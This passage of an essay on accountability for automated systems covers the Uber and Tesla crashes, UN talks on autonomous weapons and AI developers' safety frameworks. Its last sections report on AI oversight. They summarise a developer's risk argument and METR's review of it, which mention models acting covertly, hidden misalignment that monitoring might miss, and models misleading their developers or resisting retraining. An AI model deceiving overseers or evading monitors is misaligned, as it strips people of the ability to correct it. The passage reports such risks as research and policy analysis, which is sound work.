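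*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road constantly, without waiting for an alarm.

That job was hard because people are poor at monitoring automated systems, and the more reliable a system is, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Uber's operators had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake for hours while the software drove. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as deliberate but also as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

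These descriptions are compatible. An operator who watches television breaks a rule, and a company with hundreds of operators can expect some of them to break it. Uber had evidence of this. It rarely reviewed footage of its operators, yet it caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

The design also gave the operator little warning. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for blurring the difference between receiving information and controlling a system. Vasquez could take control at any moment by braking or steering, but the software did not alert her that it was repeatedly reclassifying an object ahead, or that it had detected an emergency and was waiting for her to act.

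### Uber's practices and Arizona's rules

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person could have objected to Vasquez using her phone or warned her about Herzberg.

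Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The company trained operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies, but its software was not specifically designed to handle them. The company therefore knew about the danger and relied on the operator to deal with it.

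Arizona also relied on the operator, and it scrutinized Uber less because the company had an employee in the car. The governor's executive order of 1 March 2018 required developers to submit a written statement before testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so the company did not have to submit anything.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The state had control over the tests but hardly any oversight of them. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test as Uber had done.

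The NTSB's findings and the legal outcomes were quite different:

| | NTSB's finding | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probable cause: failed to monitor the road because of her phone | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Contributed: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency | No criminal charges; settled with Herzberg's family; lost permission to test in Arizona |
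| Arizona | Contributed: insufficient oversight of testing | None |

The NTSB also counted Herzberg's decision to cross there, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor.

Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in July 2023, and the Maricopa County Superior Court put her on probation from that day (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

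The decision not to charge Uber may have been legally correct, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. The prosecutor made that decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Uber was still partly accountable, because it had to explain its conduct to the NTSB, which judged it publicly, and it reorganised its testing afterwards. But the NTSB does not assign blame and cannot punish anyone, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. The settlement also meant that no jury heard the family's claim against Uber. No manager had to explain in court why the company had removed the second operator.

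### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automated systems reverse this, with the person nearest the machine absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology's reputation. She uses "moral crumple zone" for someone held responsible for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. Such a person is also a "liability sponge", Fink's term for overseers under the EU AI Act.

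One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The pilots could not feel each other's inputs through the controls. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning began again.

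French investigators described problems with the equipment and training as well as the crew's mistakes. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor.

Elish finds the same imbalance in US aviation rules. The pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to cope, the failure is treated as the pilot's alone. Uber's software similarly reported no faults during the fatal trip, and it failed to brake hard because of how it was designed.

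The concept only partly fits Vasquez. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's touchscreen. The Air France pilots were trying to fly the aircraft with confusing information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake but wasn't watching. An operator who had watched the road and reacted a moment too late would be a better example of someone punished for a failure beyond their control.

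The other half of Elish's argument, about who escapes blame, fits the crash better. Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's last decisions and left out the decisions that had made her the only safeguard. It is reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away and Uber responsible for a test programme in which one person looking away could be fatal.

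### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Legislators can settle in advance who answers for a self-driving car. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for Great Britain by separating the person in the driving seat from the company behind the system:

- **The user-in-charge** sits where they could take control, but is not driving while the system is on. They cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds. They must still be fit to drive, and remain responsible for matters such as insurance.
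- **The authorised self-driving entity**, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The regulator can fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

If the system needs the user-in-charge to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and allow enough time for a response. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. The alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and could not have met this requirement. For cars that have no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

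However, the Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Vasquez's job was to do that, so British law would probably have treated her as an ordinary driver. The Act prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on its owner to watch the road, but it does little to protect test operators.

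Most of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers do not yet have the new immunity.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without supervision. The NTSB had warned that names such as Tesla's "Autopilot" can add to public confusion about what a car can do.

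### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

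In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. It decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver's actions. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

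McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road, but only McGee's case led a jury to consider the company's share of the fault. This is partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. McGee was also a customer and Vasquez a trained employee, so Uber arguably had more power over its driver than Tesla had over McGee. Still, the Florida jury showed that a court can hold a driver mainly responsible and also hold the company that designed the system partly responsible.

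In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups filed a brief objecting to making manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

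Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court does neither, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes, and it would leave the jury's division of fault unchanged.

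## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening in those steps. After the Uber and Tesla crashes, lawyers could at least start with the person in the driving seat. An autonomous weapon may have nobody in an equivalent position. Many diplomats and campaigners argue that nobody can be held accountable for such a weapon unless a person controls it.

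### Why control became the condition for accountability

The law of armed conflict binds states and people, not machines. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that states agreed on guiding principles based on this premise in UN talks in 2019. People must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure accountability by operating autonomous weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles therefore treat control as a means of securing accountability.

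The argument is strongest in criminal law. A court can generally convict someone of a war crime only if they had a certain intent or knowledge, such as meaning to attack civilians or knowing that an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack may have had neither. The weapon cannot stand trial, so there may be nobody to convict. Scholars call this an "accountability gap".

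Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama argued more narrowly at the UN in September 2026 that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law.

The criminal law argument does not support the broad claim. A state can be responsible for what its forces do even if no individual soldier is guilty of a crime. A general can also be accountable to a parliament, in Bovens's sense, for an attack that nobody could have stopped. Bo and colleagues describe obstacles that better control would not remove. States disagree about what the law requires of people who use these weapons, and it is unsettled whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Developers, buyers and commanders all contribute to an attack, so Thompson's problem of many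 hands applies here too. Digital logs could make some attacks by autonomous weapons easier to trace than attacks by conventional weapons. Control matters most for holding individuals criminally responsible, but that also requires an investigator and a court.

### From Article 36 to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. According to Verdiesen's *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), the group made the phrase central to the debate on autonomous weapons from 2013. States began to discuss these weapons that year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

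The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token involvement, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In a briefing paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and a standard of accountability. The last requirement makes accountability part of the definition of control, so whether control leads to accountability is no longer an open question for anyone who adopts that definition.

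The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons worked from 2024 on a draft called the "rolling text", which used other phrases:

| Version | Wording | Role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Helped to define which weapons the text covered |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | States could not use weapons that operated without it |
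| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Lawful use needed it, but the text had no separate ban on weapons that lacked it |
| September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | Compliance with the law of armed conflict required it |

Campaigners cared less about the phrase "meaningful human control" than about its role. Article 36 (2024) treated the July 2024 wording as an alternative to its own. Article 36 (2025) later supported combining a duty to ensure control with a ban where control was absent, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records such a ban in the November 2024 version. The ban was gone by December 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to its removal but accepted that the exact term mattered less.

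The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is clearer than the campaign's slogan in that it covers control and accountability in separate parts. To ensure control, states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. Forces should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switched itself off after an hour could comply even if nobody could stop it sooner, and the OECD's override clause has the same weakness.

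The part on accountability requires states to ensure that individuals answer for their use of these weapons, and to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations. This implies a forum, but the forum could be the armed forces' own investigators.

### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department had its own wording before the UN talks began. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires the department to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

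This wording is easier to satisfy than "meaningful human control". A commander exercises judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. The judgment concerns the use of force in general, so it need not include a decision about each target. US diplomats have explained that the directive does not require a person to control the weapon manually. The word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgment a particular weapon needs, much as people can dispute what "appropriate and proportionate" means in the EU AI Act.

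The rest of the directive is stricter than its best-known phrase. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. These limits on what the weapon does are a form of control, although the directive calls the aim "judgment".

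The directive is still the department's own policy, and the department can waive the review or rewrite the rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The government had not published one by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Xinhua journalist 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

### The 2026 meetings

The expert group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the group spent part of that week on the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement".

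Israel welcomed the change because readers might take the old phrase to mean continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom, which supported the change, answered that human mechanisms are only part of the controls armed forces need. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. In the new order, "control" without "human" before it could include control by software, just as ISO's definition of controllability allows for intervention by "another external agent". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft went on to specify that humans exercise the control.

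Ireland proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon operates. Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A commander can control the effects in advance by restricting where and when the weapon operates and what it may fire at. This resembles what Busuioc calls prior control, and it works even when the weapon acts faster than any person can.

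The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. However, 谭 reports that US and Russian diplomats pushed through several deletions on the last day. The deleted passages required weapons to behave predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review AI-identified targets before a strike.

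Losing the passage on predictability weakens control even though the word "control" remains. A commander can limit a weapon's effects only by knowing roughly what it will do. In August, ICRC (2026) had linked the passage to the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a separate United Nations transcript. A week later, Russia argued that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On these readings, states have agreed on a phrase, but each government decides what it means.

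In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to an account published by an advocacy group, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early on 21 November, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms that states will now elaborate "an instrument" by 2028 without having committed to binding rules.

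### Control without steering

The diplomats' difficulty is partly philosophical. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, it is not obvious what it would mean for a person to control it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions, and arrived at two conditions:

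- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its behaviour.

In a hypothetical case, the captain of a warship expects a missile attack at night. For the next two hours, the ship's automatic guns are set to fire at anything within five kilometres that flies towards the ship faster than a civilian aircraft can. The captain, who chose these settings, has trained on the system, knows when its radar is unreliable and has checked the weather. At three in the morning the guns detect a missile and destroy it within seconds. Nobody approves the shot, and nobody could have reacted in time to prevent it.

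Both conditions hold. The captain wants to protect the crew without endangering civilians, and the guns respond to those reasons, since they fire at a missile but would not fire at an approaching airliner. The result is also traceable to the captain, who chose the settings, understood them and expects to answer for them.

Either condition can fail without the other. If heavy rain makes the radar mistake a rescue helicopter for a missile, the guns no longer respond to the captain's reasons, even if an officer is sitting beside an off switch. Tracing fails if the captain has had no training and the engineer who wrote the software thought the navy would use it only on a test range, even if the guns hit only missiles.

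The Uber crash shows the reverse of the warship example. Rafaela Vasquez could brake or steer at any moment, but the car still failed the tracking condition because its software did not respond properly to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

This account gives "control" an unusual meaning. The captain chose the limits but had no control, in the ordinary sense, over the shot itself. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count the shot as under meaningful human control. They have good reasons, but a reader of a treaty might reasonably expect "human control" to mean that somebody can call off an attack.

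Tracing also provides less accountability than it may appear to. It ensures that someone could fairly answer for an attack, which solves part of the problem of many hands. But it does not create a forum, so the captain could fully meet the condition and never face an inquiry.

### The three layers of Verdiesen and colleagues

Ilse Verdiesen, who did her research while working for the Dutch army, developed a broader approach with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), they define accountability much as Bovens does and combine three perspectives on control. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions above them. Each layer needs mechanisms before, during and after the weapon's use, which gives a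 grid of nine cells.

For the warship, the grid might look like this:

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineers test the radar and build in a maximum range | The guns hold fire outside the captain's limits | Logs record each target and the reason for firing |
| Socio-technical | The captain trains the crew and chooses the settings | An officer watches the display and can suspend firing | The captain and crew review each shot |
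| Governance | Lawyers review the weapon and ministers approve the mission | Headquarters checks that the ship is following its orders | A military court or parliament questions those responsible |

The grid makes missing mechanisms easier to find. Verdiesen and colleagues compared it with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use to control military operations. They found two main gaps when they applied those instruments to autonomous weapons, and suggested a first option for a new mechanism in each of the three layers.

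The warship example shows how a gap in one cell can affect others. Suppose the guns shoot down the rescue helicopter, and the logs record the time of the shot but not the radar reading that triggered it. This technical gap damages accountability, because the captain cannot explain the shot and the court cannot test any explanation of it. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims without seeing the reasons for a risk score had a similar problem.

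A second gap could appear in the governance layer if headquarters hears about the night's events only when the ship returns to port. It could still discipline the captain, but it could not have changed the ship's orders after a first mistaken shot. Verdiesen's later dissertation concentrated on the periods before and after use, simulating planning before a flight and evaluation after it. That is sensible for weapons that nobody can reach once they are in the air, but it leaves the period of use largely to the machine.

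#### Whether "human oversight" is the right name

Verdiesen and colleagues call the complete grid "comprehensive human oversight". Verdiesen prefers "oversight" to "meaningful human control" for three reasons. Disciplines define control differently, and the literature on autonomous weapons has not produced a consistent, usable concept of meaningful control. Engineers and soldiers also understand control as the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which Verdiesen considers impossible once an autonomous weapon is on its way. Verdiesen had already argued in *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) that AI's autonomy and adaptability rule out control in the strict sense.

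The first two reasons are fair criticisms of the phrase. The third is too general, because operators of some autonomous weapons can call off an attack, and the December 2025 UN draft treated deactivation as one way to ensure control. Setting limits before launch is also control, since it constrains what the weapon can do.

"Oversight" is no clearer than the term it replaces, because the grid contains all three ideas that policymakers confuse. Choosing the guns' range is control, watching the display is oversight, and questioning the captain in court is accountability. If all nine cells had one name, a defence ministry could claim "human oversight" of a weapon because an officer watches a screen, without providing an off switch or a way to hold anyone accountable in court. The EU AI Act creates a smaller version of this problem by putting a stop button under the heading "Human oversight".

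The grid clarifies the terms as long as each cell keeps its own description. A ministry that had to fill in all nine cells would specify who can see, who can stop the weapon and who must answer. It would lose that precision if it then reported only the grid's title.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI model that the armed forces buy from a company may remain partly under the supplier's influence, unlike the warship's guns, which have one owner. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose government systems to sabotage or spying.

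On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic therefore described its say over how its models behave and what customers do with them as a safeguard against dangerous uses, while the government described the same power as a way for a private company to interfere with military operations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the value of control depends on who holds it and when they use it.

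The theories above partly support the government's concern. A commander who answers for an attack needs to know what the weapon will do. If a supplier outside the chain of command could alter the model without telling the commander, the weapon's behaviour would be harder to trace to someone who understood it. Voters can also remove a government whose military policy they dislike, but they have no such power over a company.

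The argument for the company's limits is that without them, only the Pentagon could prevent a harmful use, and it can rewrite the directive it operates under. A supplier may also know more than its customer about when its model is unreliable. That knowledge matters more now that states have deleted the predictability requirement from the UN text.

Much of the disagreement concerns two powers that are both called "control". A contract that rules out autonomous weapons limits what the customer may do, and the customer knows about the limit in advance. A supplier that can retrain or update a model can change what the product does, possibly while the customer is relying on it. A government could accept the contractual limit and still insist on approving every update, or it could reject the limit and leave the supplier able to change the model. Removing the contractual limit does not by itself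 reduce the security risk that the court described.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's continuing control over software is a reason to hold it liable for the software's defects. In the American case, such control became a reason to exclude the company. The designation did not settle who would be held accountable if a model without the requested limits contributed to an unlawful attack.

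Courts have ruled differently on the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic lost its appeals court case in September and asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

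## AI companies' safety policies

The largest AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Three of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

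The three frameworks work in broadly the same way. Each company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model comes close to having one of them. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about the assessment and any release plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint directors.

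The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the head of the company disagree. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, so the officer could arguably block a release by withholding approval. That would make the officer a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, though the officer would be opposing the head of the company that pays their salary.

Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because rival models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the two executives' approval of the Risk Report is not enough, and the board and the Trust must approve it too. The stricter rule makes sense, since every developer could use the same argument about every other. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

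Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a significantly riskier model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis from when it recognises the risk, so employees may be working with the model before anyone outside the company has read about it.

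OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025 and confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

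Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company could release a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after the "appropriate" governance body accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a section on governance. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the company.

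| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | Section 3.4, step 3: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Appendix B: the chief executive or a person they designate | Deployment review, 2025 version: an internal governance body |
| Who reviews the decision? | Section 3.4, step 4: the board and the Trust receive it afterwards. Section 3.6: outside reviewers comment on some Risk Reports | Appendix B: the Safety Advisory Group beforehand, and the board's Safety and Security Committee | Deployment review, 2025 version: the same internal body. Summary of the framework: outside parties where "appropriate" |
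| Who can halt it? | Section 3.4, steps 3 and 5: the two executives, and the board or the Trust if marginal risk is a major argument | Appendix B: the chief executive and the board. 2025 agreement with California: the Safety and Security Committee | Deployment review, 2025 version: the internal body, by rejecting the safety case |
| Who outside can impose a consequence? | Nobody under the policy | Nobody under the framework. 2025 agreements: the attorneys general of Delaware and California | No specific body in the 2025 version |

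The last row covers only the frameworks and the 2025 agreements. Regulators and courts have their own powers, and a company's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive regardless of the safety framework.

### What Anthropic counts as accountability

Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy in February as a way to increase the "transparency and accountability of our decision-making". The current text lists eight governance measures meant to promote "internal and external accountability". Under them, Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and briefs the Trust regularly. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff, former staff or job candidates from raising safety concerns.

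These measures let more people see what the company does and make it easier for an employee to object in public. In Bovens's terms, they help an existing forum but do not create a new one. The procedure for reporting breaches of the policy comes closer to doing so. Anthropic must investigate each report, correct any breach it confirms, and update the board every quarter. The board can therefore question the executives about particular failures.

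About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the check excludes "substantive outcomes". If the executives completed every step and then released a dangerous model, the firm could correctly report that they had complied.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Other organisations might separate these roles. Anthropic has partly dealt with the conflict between them by letting employees complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and by having at least one board member receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

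### Oversight of the model and oversight of the company

AI companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. In these documents, "human oversight" instead means people overseeing the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. It says Claude should give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may disagree with an instruction, object through legitimate channels or refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent people from retraining it or shutting it down.

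In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the Model Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

In both documents, people oversee the model, and oversight includes the power to correct it, so the word also covers control, as it does in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In the safety frameworks, oversight applies to the company. OpenAI's board oversees the executives who approve releases, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company implements its policy.

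A company's models can be under human oversight even when nobody oversees the company. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model sometimes gives useful advice on making nerve agents, and the chief executive releases it anyway. If the model accepts every correction the developer makes, it is fully under human oversight in the constitution's sense, even if nobody reviewed the chief executive's decision. The developer could truthfully tell a legislator that "human oversight" is built into its models, and the legislator might take this to mean that somebody checks the developer.

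A model that never resists correction is only as safe as the people who correct it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's instructors disagree about safety. The company bases this on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any claim to special wisdom. This argument justifies the company's control by its accountability, so its strength depends on the arrangements that hold the company accountable.

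Anthropic recognises that its own staff could misuse its models. Its policy recommends that developers with very advanced models restrict what employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with them. These restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, but the chief executive would still help to decide whether to release the models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Claude may find a weak argument that the developers missed, but they trained it, and one of the risks under assessment is that models like it might mislead their developers.

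### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The best evidence on outside review comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

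Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report by then. Anthropic intends to work towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. For now, METR's reviews resemble the after-the-fact examination in Busuioc's account of EU agencies.

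An early review shows that METR's comments can have some effect. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version.

#### The October review

The August Risk Report covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued in eight steps that the risk of catastrophe was low. It first claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Later steps concerned how likely hidden misalignment was and whether monitoring and other safeguards would catch it.

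In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. This is less reassuring than full agreement with Anthropic's argument would be, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

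Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, that version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only a reviewer with access to the unpublished material could have warned the public of this.

Although Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, it did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company commented and kept all its conclusions, so the review was independent in its result.

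#### The November assessments

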